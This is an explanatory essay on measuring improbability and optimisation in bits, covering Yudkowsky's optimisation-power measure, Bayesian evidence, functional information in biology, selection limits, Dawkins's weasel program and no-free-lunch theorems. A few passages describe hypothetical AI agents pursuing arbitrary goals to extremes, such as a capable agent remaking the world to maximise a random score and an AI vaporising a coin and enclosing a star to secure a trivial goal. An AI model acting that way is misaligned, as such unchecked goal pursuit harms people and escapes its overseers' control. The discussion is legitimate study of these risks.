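# Why good outcomes are unlikely by chance: the argument from bits, optimisation and large outcome spaces

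## The argument and the ideas it needs

According to the argument from bits, if only a tiny share of the possible outcomes is good, a process that does not select for good outcomes will rarely produce one. For example, a combination lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 settings, and only one opens it. Someone who sets the dials at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the lock, so it would not take bad luck to fail.

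Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence whose blog posts gave the argument its present form, uses a larger case in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion shuffles to get a play as good as one of Shakespeare's. He and others have applied the same reasoning to cars, living things, the goals of AI systems and the long-term future of civilisation. Those cases are much harder than the lock because nobody can list the outcomes, people disagree about which ones are good, and it is often unclear whether the process resembles blind spinning.

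### Outcomes, baselines and targets

The *outcome space* is the set of all results that count as possible in a given question. For the lock, it is the 10,000 settings. For a Toyota Corolla, Yudkowsky's example in *Optimization* (2008), it is every possible arrangement of the car's roughly 10^29 atoms.

The *baseline distribution* gives each outcome the probability it has when nothing selects for better ones. For the lock, 1/10,000 per setting is a sensible baseline. Somebody has to choose the baseline, and a poor choice gives silly results. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls a news interview with a man who planned to play a new Australian lottery and put his odds at fifty-fifty, because either he would win or he wouldn't. If he had given equal probability to each combination of balls instead, he would have got one chance in several million, which is also how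 often the machine would draw his combination.

The *target set* contains the outcomes that count as good enough by some stated standard, and a stricter standard makes it smaller. Yudkowsky estimates that if someone tried one random arrangement of the Corolla's atoms per Planck interval (about 10^-43 seconds), many ages of the universe would pass before even a wheeled wagon turned up. Only a small fraction of the arrangements that roll are running vehicles, and only a small fraction of running vehicles are at least as good as the Corolla. Mixing up just the air conditioner's parts would nearly always yield a car without working air conditioning. Some arrangements of the same atoms would be faster or safer than the Corolla, so the argument uses the probability of doing at least as well as the Corolla.

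### Improbability in bits

Write P(G) for the baseline probability of the target set G. Its improbability in bits is

k = −log₂ P(G), which is the same as P(G) = 2^−k.

One bit stands for one halving of the probability.

| Event | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A fair coin lands heads | 1/2 | 1 |
| Three fair coins all land heads | 1/8 | 3 |
| Ten fair coins all land heads | 1/1,024 | 10 |
| Blind spinning opens the four-dial lock | 1/10,000 | 13.3 |
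| Twenty fair coins all land heads | 1/1,048,576 | 20 |
| A lottery ticket matches six balls out of seventy | 1/131,115,985 | 27.0 |

The scale is logarithmic, so an event of 20 bits is about a thousand times less probable than an event of 10 bits. The bits of independent requirements add up, so opening two such locks by random spinning is an event of 26.6 bits, or 1 chance in 100 million. Yudkowsky uses the same scale to measure the power of whatever produced a result, based on how improbable a result at least as good was under the baseline.

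### Bits of evidence

Bits can also measure how strongly an observation supports one hypothesis over another. The rule for this is Bayes' rule in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds compare the probabilities of the two hypotheses before the observation, and the posterior odds compare them after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, gives the example of a population with one sick patient for every four healthy ones. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, so the patient's chance of being sick rises from 20% to about 43%.

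Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, as Yudkowsky (2016) explains in *Bayes' rule*, a page on the website Arbital. In the medical case the prior is −2 bits, the test adds 1.58 bits, and the posterior is −0.42 bits. A second test would add its own bits, provided its errors are independent of the first test's. If the two tests go wrong for the same reason, they add fewer bits together than the sum of what each adds alone.

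A hypothesis with a small enough prior can remain unlikely even after a good deal of evidence for it. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes *Bayesian Updating* (2022) give the example of Marfan syndrome, a genetic disorder that affects about 1 person in 15,000. A certain eye feature occurs in 70% of people with the syndrome and 7% of people without it. Seeing the feature multiplies the odds of the syndrome by ten, which is 3.3 bits of evidence. The prior was −13.9 bits, so the posterior is −10.6 bits, or odds of about 1 to 1,500. In a more extreme example on the Arbital page, 5 bits of evidence raise the log odds from −30 bits to −25.

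This report uses bits to measure both improbability and odds, in slightly different ways. Getting heads on a fair coin has an improbability of 1 bit, but its odds are even, which is 0 bits. For rare events the two measures are nearly the same size, with opposite signs. A chance of 1 in 1,024 has an improbability of 10 bits, and its odds of 1 to 1,023 are −9.999 bits.

### The three premises

With these terms in hand, the argument has three premises.

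1. **Smallness.** Under the baseline, good outcomes have a total probability of 2^−k, and k is large.
2. **No aim.** Nothing in the process selects outcomes for being good.
3. **No accidental tilt.** A process without such an aim reaches good outcomes about as often as the baseline implies.

*Conclusion:* expect a good outcome with a probability of about 2^−k.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 2 places the process in the class that premise 3 covers, premise 3 equates its success rate with the baseline rate, and premise 1 gives that rate. Nobody would dispute any of the premises for blind spinning of a clean lock.

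Premise 3 is easy to overlook because it sounds like a repeat of premise 2. Suppose that dirt has built up inside the lock, so that each dial comes to rest at 7 whenever somebody spins it. The lock then opens every time if the combination is 7777, and never if it is 7778. Premise 2 holds in both cases, because the dirt does not select for open locks, but neither success rate is the baseline of 1 in 10,000. Having no aim removes only one of the reasons why a process might depart from the baseline.

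Premise 3 has a partial defence. Someone who knows that the dials stick, but not at which digit or what the combination is, should still give the lock a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening. The premise can therefore be reasonable as a description of what a forecaster should expect, even where it is false about the actual lock. But this defence works only if the digits at which the dials stick are unrelated to the combination. If the locksmith had chosen the combination by spinning the same dials, 1 in 10,000 would be far too low.

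Two processes that don't aim at good outcomes can still differ enormously in how good their outcomes are. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares two AI agents that have no information about what their designer wants. Premise 2 holds for both. The first agent also has no information about its surroundings. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, would fall over and lie there, useless and harmless. The second agent is extremely capable and understands its surroundings, but it maximises an arbitrary score, such as the output of another untrained network that rates camera images. It would do everything in its power to bring about whatever scores highest, which might look nothing like the world we know.

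In their model, nearly all outcomes are almost worthless to the designer, so a uniform draw from the outcome space would almost certainly go badly. The capable agent with the arbitrary score does about as badly as a uniform draw. The clumsy one does far better because it is not competent enough to move the world away from its present, tolerable state. Marklund and colleagues assume this gap and motivate it with examples, but do not measure it. Even so, the robot on the floor is a believable example of an unaimed process that does much better than a uniform draw.

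One could respond by changing the baseline to match what clumsy agents actually bring about. Premise 3 then holds for the clumsy agent, but premise 1 fails, because tolerable outcomes are common under the new baseline. Both premises have to hold for the *same* baseline, and a distribution that makes good outcomes look very rare may not describe any actual process. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky measures improbability against "some prior measure that describes the unoptimized probabilities". If the measure does describe them, premise 3 holds automatically, and only the rarity of good outcomes under that measure still has to be shown.

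### Forward and backward

People use the argument in two directions. In the *forward use*, a forecaster believes that nothing steers a process towards good outcomes, and so predicts that it will go badly. Yudkowsky calls such a forecast an "antiprediction" in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. One example is "You won't win the lottery", which stays close to the baseline because it doesn't single out one combination among millions, though it can sound bold to somebody who has been picturing the win.

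In the *backward use*, an observer starts from a good result and infers that something selected it. The observer uses the odds form of Bayes' rule to compare the hypothesis that a selector was present with the hypothesis that none was. If a selector would almost certainly have succeeded, and success without one had a probability of 2^−k, then the good result gives k bits of evidence for a selector. For example, finding the four-dial lock open after a stranger's single attempt gives 13.3 bits of evidence that the stranger knew the combination.

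The backward use also needs a prior, which the forward use does not. If someone wins a lottery by matching six balls drawn from seventy, the win is 27 bits of evidence that they rigged the draw. If the prior odds of rigging were one to a billion, or about −30 bits, they are now −3 bits, and luck is still the more likely explanation by about 8 to 1.

A good result is evidence against more than just premise 2. The open lock is evidence that the stranger knew the combination, but also that the dials stick at the right digits. An observer who rules out luck still has to decide whether something selected the outcome or the process was tilted towards it.

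A selector also doesn't have to be a mind. Yudkowsky reports in *Optimization* that popular audiences usually ask him whether this is the creationist argument that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit. He answers that the creationists are right about the box but ignore natural selection, which retains the chance mutations that work and over a few billion years accumulates enough of them to make a rabbit. So the backward use, where it succeeds, shows that something selected the outcome, but not who or what did.

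### Where the argument comes from

The idea behind premise 1 is older than its expression in bits. Yudkowsky opens *Optimization* with a line from the biologist Richard Dawkins, to the effect that there are vastly more ways of being dead than of being alive. In posts on the blog Overcoming Bias during 2008, he turned that idea into a measure, and in January 2009, in *Value is Fragile*, he applied it to the whole future. He writes that valuable things appear "because a goal system that values them takes action to create them", so without the influence of human values, nothing would work towards a worthwhile world. He concludes, "Let go of the steering wheel, and the Future crashes." He thinks the target is small because losing a single feature of human values, such as the dislike of endless repetition, could remove nearly all of a future's worth.

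The claim about valuable things is too strong as a universal law, since natural harbours are valuable to sailors and nobody made them. The argument from bits requires only the weaker claim that things of many bits don't regularly turn up by chance. This is consistent with things of few bits doing so all the time.

In the discussion under the post, which appears as *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a commenter raised a harder case. Human values came from a process that wasn't directed at producing them, so the commenter asked whether the universe was terribly lucky to have produced them. The reply was that people call evolution's path fortunate because they judge it by the values it gave them. This is a fair answer about the past, because no human standard existed beforehand for evolution to meet or miss, and so there was no improbable success to explain. It offers no reassurance about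 the future, because the standard now exists and an unsteered process could well miss it.

The same discussion contains the argument in its shortest form, in a comparison with a losing lottery ticket: "big space, small target, poor aim". The first two phrases make up premise 1 and the third is a version of premise 2, but premise 3 is missing. A lottery doesn't need premise 3 because the drawing machine is designed to prevent any tilt, but nothing comparable prevents tilt in the future of civilisation. Another commenter objected that the central claim was "not even properly defined", and suggested that defining it would require specifying an enumeration of possible utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes) and then claiming that a random sample from it would be dull. This is in effect a request for a baseline, which *Value is Fragile* does not provide. For the defence of his claim,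 Yudkowsky refers the reader to about three quarters of his earlier posts.

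## Measuring optimisation in bits

Yudkowsky's *optimisation power* puts a single result on the scale of bits. Calculating it takes three steps:

1. Rank all the outcomes from worst to best, allowing ties.
2. Add up the baseline probabilities of every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one achieved, including that one.
3. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of the total.

For an achieved outcome x, this gives

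OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome ranking at least as high as x).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong that reviews several such measures, gives an example in which someone achieves the second best of eight outcomes. If all eight are equally likely, the baseline probability of doing at least that well is 2/8, or 1/4, so the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the fifth best 0.68 bits. The worst would score 0 bits, because every outcome is at least as good as the worst.

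Whoever chooses the ranking must do so before seeing the result. Otherwise they could put whichever setting came up at the top, and a blind spin of the four-dial lock would score 13.3 bits.

Outcomes on a continuum can't be counted, but the baseline distribution still gives the probability of doing at least as well. Suppose a traveller who ignores the timetable takes between 30 and 70 minutes to cross a city by bus, with every duration equally likely. The probability of crossing in 35 minutes or less is 1/8, so a 35-minute crossing scores 3 bits. A crossing of 32.5 minutes scores 4 bits, because the probability of doing at least as well is 1/16.

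An action with uncertain results gets the average score of the outcomes it might lead to. For example, an action that leads equally often to the best and second-best of eight outcomes scores 2.5 bits. A reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* argued that this average is a better measure of an optimiser than any single result, which might be lucky or unlucky. The reader imagined a machine that tries three times to solve a puzzle with eight possible states, reaching the second-best state twice and the best state once, for a total of 7 bits. But the machine might nearly always reach the best state, in which case 7 bits is too low a measure of its ability.

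### The comparison with entropy

Entropy, measured in bits, is the uncertainty about which state a system is in. For N equally likely states it is log₂ N, so the system with eight outcomes starts with 3 bits. If someone forces the system into one of the two best states without controlling which, 1 bit remains. The entropy has fallen by 2 bits, which is also the score for the second-best outcome. Yudkowsky therefore describes optimisation power as the "negentropy" (negative entropy) of a system relative to a preference ordering.

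He illustrates this with a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Nobody knows which way it is set until someone forces it to the safe position. This reduces the switch's entropy from 1 bit to 0. By the second law of thermodynamics, that bit must go somewhere else, and a single photon of waste heat radiated into space can carry it away without affecting anything people care about.

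On this account, optimisation moves entropy out of the things people care about and into things they don't. Yudkowsky argues that the second law of thermodynamics would make optimisation impossible if people cared equally about every physical detail, including the photon. One reader asked whether another mind might see the same operation as a way of making photons that happened to hit a switch. The formula allows for this, because a result's score depends on whose ranking is used.

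### What an unselected draw scores

A blind draw from the outcome space usually scores more than zero. Let U be the baseline probability of doing at least as well as the draw did. In a continuous space without ties, a blind draw has a 10% chance of landing in the top tenth, a 50% chance of landing in the top half, and so on. So U is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the average score is

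∫₀¹ −log₂ u du = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits.

This holds whatever shape the baseline distribution has. With eight equally likely outcomes, the average is a little lower, at 1.09 bits. In the continuous case, half of all blind draws score at least 1 bit, a quarter score at least 2, and about one in a thousand scores at least 10. A single score of 2 bits is therefore no sign that anything selected the outcome.

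Adding scores can make this problem worse. Scores from independent systems add, so ten blind draws in ten separate systems total 14.4 bits on average. A single result with that score would have a probability of about 1 in 22,000, yet nothing unusual has happened. The sum corresponds to the probability of doing at least as well in all ten systems at once, and it leaves out the many other combinations that would have produced an equally high total. A long list of modest successes should be compared with 1.44 bits per item rather than zero.

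### Objections to the measure

Optimisation power depends on how the outcomes are ranked but not on how much better one is than another. Saving the world with the switch scores 1 bit, and so does rigging a coin toss to get out of washing the dishes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes someone who achieves the second best of three outcomes. Intuitively, this is a greater feat if the second is nearly as good as the first than if it is barely better than the third, but the score is 0.58 bits in both cases.

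Yudkowsky suggests that an observer who knows how much each outcome is worth can measure how improbably high a plan's expected value is among all possible plans. This uses the sizes of the differences between outcomes to rank the plans, but the last step still counts how many plans do at least as well. A commenter on the 2023 post defended using only an ordering, arguing that numerical values are necessary for choosing between gambles, such as a 70% chance of something good and a 60% chance of something better. Natural selection involves no such choice, because random mutations arise and some of them die out. If the aim is to measure optimisation in general, including the kind that involves no mind, an ordering may be the only information available.

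The score also does not measure how hard the result was to achieve. One reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next toss. The AI could vaporise the coin, then build a structure around a star to power its checks that the coin is gone, and still score no more than about 1 bit.

Another reader compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same, so only two strings qualify and success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form an audio file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, but most people would find this task much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve.

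Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy to readers because their minds produced the short program without noticeable effort. Somebody who could only submit random strings and learn whether each one passed would find it harder. He thinks effort depends on who is searching, since a problem that defeats one mind may be trivial for another. He would therefore treat "impressiveness" as a separate, more complicated notion that includes optimisation power. For instance, people judging a feat tend to take the obvious solutions for granted. Deep Blue's programmers had to write the chess program only once, while the program has to search for good moves in every game.

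I find this a fair defence of the measure, but it limits what the score can tell anyone about the process behind a result.

 

The measure also leaves out the number of attempts. Trying random options and keeping the best raises the score by roughly one bit each time the number of tries doubles, and several readers objected that an exhaustive search would get the maximum score. In the LessWrong thread *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant replied that the measure already accounts for resources such as computing time and memory, because a system that spends all its time calculating achieves nothing. This reply works for a complete system with particular hardware and a deadline, but not for an algorithm considered in the abstract, whose score depends on how long it runs. Yudkowsky keeps the score as it is and reserves the word "intelligence" for *efficient* optimisation across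 many domains, which takes the resources used into account.

The most serious difficulty for the argument from bits is the baseline. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that compressing the human genome into a short program is probably the same task whether the search space contains all programs under 1 gigabyte or all programs under 10 gigabytes. But if every program in the space is equally likely, the larger space adds about 72 billion bits to the score for finding the same program.

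A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* made a similar point about getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If the baseline probability is 1/4 in Berkeley and 1/1,000 in the desert, getting a taco scores 2 bits in Berkeley and about 10 in the desert. These scores seem right, but only because the baseline already accounts for where tacos are. The commenter concluded that finding the correct baseline is "the entire problem, basically".

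Another commenter worried that an observer who understood an optimiser completely would never be surprised by it, so its score would fall to zero. The reply was that the baseline is what the observer would expect if no optimiser were present, whatever they actually believe. This answers the worry in principle, but the observer has to imagine the world without the optimiser but otherwise unchanged, and there is no general method for doing that. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact scores for most real problems. He regards the measure as an ideal standard, much like exact Bayesian updating.

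Checkers shows how much can depend on these choices. A reader had argued that finding the highest of many peaks takes more power than climbing a single hill, even if the results are equally improbable. Yudkowsky replied that this reasoning seemed to imply, absurdly, that checkers now required no optimisation power because a recent program played it provably correctly, "since you can solve it as deterministically as water running downhill". Some readers took him literally and objected, and a later comment called the program the most powerful possible optimiser for checkers from the standard starting position.

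Under the formula, however, the program's score depends on the baseline and the opponent. If the baseline is random legal moves, a win scores many bits against a strong opponent, but only 1 bit against an opponent so weak that random moves win half the time. If the baseline includes the program's own code, the program's moves are certain and the score is zero.

### Measures that use utilities

Several people have tried to build a measure that reflects how much better one outcome is than another. They start from a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that an agent with consistent preferences always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The zero point and unit of these numbers are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. A good measure should therefore give the same score if we add a constant to every utility or multiply them all by a positive number.

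*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers replacing the share of baseline probability with a share of baseline expected utility. With utility measured relative to the worst outcome, the new score is minus the logarithm of the fraction of expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Changing the utility function's zero point or unit doesn't change the score.

This variant fails in the three-outcome case that motivated it. The worst outcome contributes nothing to the total, so the best two contribute all of it, and the second best scores 0 bits however good it is. Even the best outcome scores only 0.014 bits if the three are equally likely and have utilities of 0, 1 and 100, because it supplies 100/101 of the total.

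The post instead rejects the variant because it depends too heavily on the worst outcome. Adding an outcome with zero probability and an enormously negative utility changes every score. The post says this can push the score as low as one likes, but the formula gives a different result. In the example above, adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000,000 raises the best outcome's score from 0.014 bits to 1.58, Yudkowsky's original score. The objection still stands, because an outcome that cannot happen should not affect the score.

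John Wentworth, another writer on LessWrong, instead converts utilities into a probability distribution in which each outcome's probability is proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code designed for that distribution. But the difference in bits between two actions is the difference in their expected utilities. Two actions with expected utilities of 1 and 3 differ by 2 bits, and multiplying all the utilities by ten turns this into 20 bits without changing any preference.

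In a follow-up three months later, the writers of the 2023 post listed six exact requirements for a measure that compares an action with the baseline:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities produce only small changes in the score.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Adding a constant to all utilities leaves it unchanged.
- An action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores zero.
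- An action with a higher expected utility always gets a higher score.
- If someone chooses between two actions at random, the score of the mixture is the weighted average of the two scores.

A seventh, informal requirement was that the measure be "interesting and not weird", and in particular that it offer more than expected utility does. The writers proved that any measure meeting the first six requirements is just expected utility, with the baseline's expected utility as the zero point and some choice of unit.

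The proof starts from the averaging requirement, which makes an action's score the average of fixed numbers attached to the outcomes. Since higher expected utility always means a higher score, those numbers rank every gamble exactly as the original utilities do. A standard theorem of decision theory then implies that they are the original utilities, up to a choice of zero and unit, and the fourth requirement fixes the zero. The requirements leave some freedom in how the unit depends on the baseline and the utilities, so the paper presents the result as moderately strong evidence, not proof, that no interesting measure meets all six.

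Yudkowsky's measure meets three of the six. It jumps when two outcomes become exactly tied, because the one that was worse now counts as at least as good as the other. It also gives positive scores to doing nothing, as the average of 1.44 bits for a blind draw shows. And it can favour the worse of two actions. Suppose three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle one has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that leads to the best or the worst with equal probability has an expected utility of only 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

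The follow-up also describes a proposal by Scott Garrabrant that gives up the averaging requirement and keeps the other five. It scores an action by the smallest change to the baseline distribution that would give an expected utility at least as high as the action does. The size of the change is measured in bits by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. An action that leaves expected utility the same requires no change to the baseline, so it scores zero.

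For Yudkowsky's switch, raising the chance of safety from 50% to 75% scores 0.21 bits on this measure, and raising it to 99% scores 2.33. Making safety certain scores infinitely many bits because of the order in which the proposal compares the two distributions. Comparing them in the opposite order would give 1 bit, the same as Yudkowsky's measure.

One commenter questioned whether the score should follow expected utility. If a menial job pays more than an armed robbery, the fifth requirement gives the job the higher score, even if getting away with the robbery is much harder. One of the writers replied that people may want to give credit only for *useful* optimisation. The disagreement is partly about what "optimisation" should mean, which a formula cannot settle.

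The argument from bits doesn't require solving most of these problems. Its first premise requires a target set and a baseline, and we can specify both without exact utilities. But every measure discussed here except Wentworth's compares the result with a baseline, so using any of those measures still requires choosing one.

### Functional information in biology

Biologists use the same formula under another name. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, define the functional information of a system as

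I(E) = −log₂ F(E),

where F(E) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform a given function at least as well as level E. Jack Szostak, one of the paper's four authors, had introduced the idea in 2003 for molecules of RNA. Performance of the function takes the place of a preference ordering, and in the basic version every configuration is equally likely.

Hazen and colleagues' introductory example is a ten-letter message that brings the fire department to a house at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. There are 26¹⁰ strings of ten letters, or about 141 trillion. The researchers estimate that around 1,000 of them would work, including "FIREONMAIN" and some misspellings. Narrowing all the strings down to those 1,000 takes about 37 bits. The figure of 1,000 is a rough, untested guess.

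They got firmer numbers from Avida, a computer platform on which small programs copy themselves, mutate and evolve. They generated programs at random, typically 10 million at a time, and checked which ones could carry out a logical or arithmetic operation. About 1 in 1,000 could do so at least once, which is 10 bits. Such sampling can't measure very rare abilities. An ability that appears once in a sample of 10 million has an estimated improbability of about 23 bits, and anything much rarer will probably not appear.

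The improbability did not always rise smoothly with performance. Among programs of 300 instructions, for example, the curve for one logical operation had a gap between 48 and 49 executions in every repetition of the experiment. Hazen and colleagues suggest that the programs fall into distinct families of solutions, each with its own maximum. The number of programs that do well enough drops sharply just above the maximum of a large family. A slightly stricter standard can therefore add many more bits at some levels of performance than at others.

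*Informational Complexity and Functional Activity of RNA Structures* (Carothers, Oestreich and colleagues, 2004) measured how much information it takes to specify the best binding structure of each of eleven RNA molecules that bind to GTP, a small molecule found in cells. Binding ten times as tightly required about 10 more bits, the equivalent of fixing five more positions in the sequence. Structures that bind ten times as tightly are therefore about 1,000 times rarer among random sequences. Binding strength varied nearly a thousandfold across the eleven RNAs, according to *Solution structure of an informationally complex high-affinity RNA aptamer to GTP*, a later study of one of them.

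That RNA has an information content of about 45 bits, which means that roughly 1 in 35 trillion random sequences has its structure. Experiments of this type can start with as many as 10¹⁶ random sequences, and a pool of that size should contain nearly 300 copies of the structure before selection. The 45 bits describe only one structure. Functional information counts every sequence that binds at least as tightly, so it is lower if other structures also bind that well.

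*On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* extends the measure to things that nobody designed and that do not reproduce, such as sand dunes. A dune's degree of function might be the smallest disturbance that would destroy it, so the most persistent dunes rank highest. Wind can produce dunes that score well on this measure even though nothing selects them for human purposes. The same dunes could score quite differently if ranked by what people want from the sand.

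## How a process supplies the bits

Premise 2 requires that nothing in the process selects outcomes for being good. The simplest way to violate it is to make many random draws and keep the best one. Each draw is still random, and selection happens only when somebody compares the draws.

### The best of many draws

Since U, the baseline probability of doing at least as well as a blind draw did, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, −ln U behaves like the lifetime of a light bulb that lasts a year on average and doesn't age. Keeping the best of n draws is like waiting for the last of n such bulbs to fail. The first failure takes 1/n of a year on average, the second takes a further 1/(n − 1), and the last bulb, once it is alone, takes a full year. The total is the nth harmonic number, H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits:

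expected optimisation power of the best of n draws = H_n / ln 2.

| Number of draws | Expected score of the best draw, in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 2.16 |
| 32 | 5.86 |
| 1,024 | 10.83 |
| 2,048 | 11.83 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.83 |

For large n the score is close to log₂ n + 0.83, so each further bit requires doubling n. Success is still not certain, since someone who spins the four-dial lock at random 10,000 times has a 37% chance of never opening it.

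Selection adds bits only on the ranking used to decide which draw to keep. Suppose a buyer looks at 1,024 random car designs and keeps the one with the nicest colour. If colour is unrelated to safety, the chosen car scores an average of 10.8 bits for colour but only 1.44 for safety, which is also the average safety score of a single random draw. A process can therefore select very strongly and still satisfy premise 2, as long as its ranking is unrelated to the standard of goodness.

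### Keeping partial successes

When each extra bit doubles the work, a search soon becomes impractical. Richard Dawkins illustrated this in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". The line has 28 characters, each of which could be any of 26 letters or a space. There are therefore 27²⁸ possible strings, or about 10⁴⁰, so drawing the line at random in one try is a 133-bit event. A computer that tried a billion random strings per second would need, on average, about 27 trillion times the age of the universe to find it.

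Now suppose the computer keeps partial successes. It starts with a random string, changes one random character to a random symbol, and keeps the change unless it reduces the number of characters that match the line. When i characters are wrong, the next change corrects one with probability i/28 × 1/27, so the wait for the next correction averages 756/i changes. These waits add up to about 2,900 changes for the whole line. Dawkins's own program bred many copies of the string in each generation, but it was quick for the same reason.

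The line is still just as rare among the 10⁴⁰ strings, but the computer can now solve each character separately, so the possibilities add instead of multiplying. The same would happen with a faulty four-dial combination lock that clicked whenever a dial reached the right digit. A thief would need to try at most 40 settings to open it, compared with up to 10,000 for a silent lock.

The process gets its bits from the comparisons. A searcher who gets q yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^q strings, so identifying one string among 27²⁸ with certainty takes at least 134 answers. Asking "Is it exactly this string?" yields only about 10⁻³⁸ bits on average, because the answer is almost always no, and a no rules out only one string. Asking whether a change has added a match yields about 0.23 bits at the start, when roughly one change in 27 adds one.

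The usual objection, which Dawkins raised himself, is that the programmer chose the target in advance. The program compares every string with a stored copy of the line, so it already contained the 133 bits before the search began. Living things have no such distant target. This is a good objection to the program as a model of evolution, but the example still shows that an outcome's improbability in a single draw is a poor guide to whether cumulative selection can reach it. The part of the program that changes the characters uses only a score, not the line itself, and would work equally well with a score from another source. The possible sources of such a score matter a great deal for design arguments.

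### Natural selection

In natural selection, the score is reproduction. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* describes the geneticist Motoo Kimura as one of the first to treat selection as a way of gathering information about the environment. In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a general limit on how fast selection can gather this information.

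One way to measure the information that selection has supplied is to compare the probability distribution for a population that evolved with selection to the one that mutation and chance alone would produce. The information is the relative entropy of the first distribution with respect to the second, measured in bits. DNA has four possible letters at each position, so if selection fixes the letters at n positions and leaves the rest random, it has supplied 2n bits.

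The limit depends on how much individuals differ in fitness, meaning their expected number of offspring. If g is a genetic type, x_g is its share of the population and w_g its fitness relative to the average, then the variation in fitness is

C = Σ x_g w_g log₂ w_g.

C is zero when every individual has the same fitness. In a population of N individuals, selection can add at most kNC bits per generation, where k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents.

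Hledík and colleagues give the example of a sexual population with an effective size of 10,000 and a C of 0.03. The limit is then 600 bits per generation, or 600 million bits in a million generations, which is 10% of the human genome's maximum of 6 billion bits. They think it unlikely that this much actually accumulated, because some selection was probably strong, which uses up more variation in fitness per bit, and because changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains. Even so, their limit is about N times higher than some earlier limits, which would allow only about 30,000 bits over the same period.

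The earlier limits hold for very strong selection. Suppose a new mutation starts in one individual out of 100. By chance alone it has a 1 in 100 probability of eventually spreading to everyone, so guaranteeing that it spreads supplies 6.6 bits. If only the carrier reproduces, the mutation is guaranteed to spread to everyone in a single generation, which uses one unit of C per bit. Weak selection over many generations can supply up to 100 bits per unit in the same population, although the mutation is then much less certain to spread. Strong selection supplies fewer bits per unit because much of it goes into making the mutation spread *quickly*, which doesn't affect the final result.

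Weak selection can supply many bits in total when many genes affect the same trait. In one simulation, each member of a population of 40 had 1,000 genes. Each gene had two possible variants, one of which raised fitness by 1%. With selection, the average gene carried only 0.088 bits, but the 1,000 genes together carried 88 bits. An average of 0.088 bits corresponds to a 67% chance of having the better variant, compared with the 50% expected without selection.

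Selection must also maintain these bits, because mutation keeps disrupting them. Sexual reproduction helps by shuffling genes between individuals, which can separate a good variant from the bad ones it occurs with. In the simulations, populations without this shuffling held less information for the same variation in fitness.

All of these bits are bits of reproductive success in a particular environment. They count as bits of goodness only where the traits that aid reproduction also happen to be good by the standard being used.

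### Why the arrangement of good outcomes matters

Stepwise search works only if small changes to a fairly good outcome often enough produce one that is at least as good. For example, in one word puzzle the player changes one letter at a time, and every intermediate string must be an English word. COLD becomes WARM in four steps, by way of CORD, CARD and WARD. Only a few thousand of the 456,976 four-letter strings are words, but enough of them differ by a single letter that the player can move between many of them. No other word differs from HIPPOPOTAMUS by a single letter, so the player cannot reach it or leave it.

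The rarity of good outcomes therefore doesn't determine how easily a search can reach them, and Premise 1 concerns only their rarity. A stepwise search can easily reach a 133-bit target if outcomes score higher the closer they are to it, but can fail to reach even a 40-bit target if they don't. Scoring can also lead a search away from its target. If each additional match lowered a string's score, except when all 28 characters were right, the computer would move steadily away from Dawkins's line.

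In the extreme case, one option scores 1 and all the others score 0, like a needle in a haystack. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, use such problems to study the limits of search. If the needle is equally likely to be any of N options, a method that never repeats a guess needs (N + 1)/2 guesses on average, whatever order it tries them in. For the four-dial lock, this is about 5,000 guesses.

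### The no-free-lunch theorems

A natural question is whether some search method works well on every problem. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a "no free lunch" theorem that rules this out under one particular assumption. Let X be a finite set of options and Y a finite set of scores. A problem is a function that gives each option a score. A search method tries an option, learns its score, and uses everything it has seen to choose the next untried option. The theorem is as follows:

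*If every function from X to Y is equally probable, all search methods have the same expected performance, on any measure that depends only on the sequence of scores they find.*

When every function is equally probable, the scores of different options are independent. The scores already seen don't help predict the rest, and any untried option is equally likely to have any score. A method that climbs towards higher scores therefore finds the maximum no sooner, on average, than one that heads for lower scores. For example, with three options and scores of 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions, and any method that tries two different options finds a 1 on exactly six of them.

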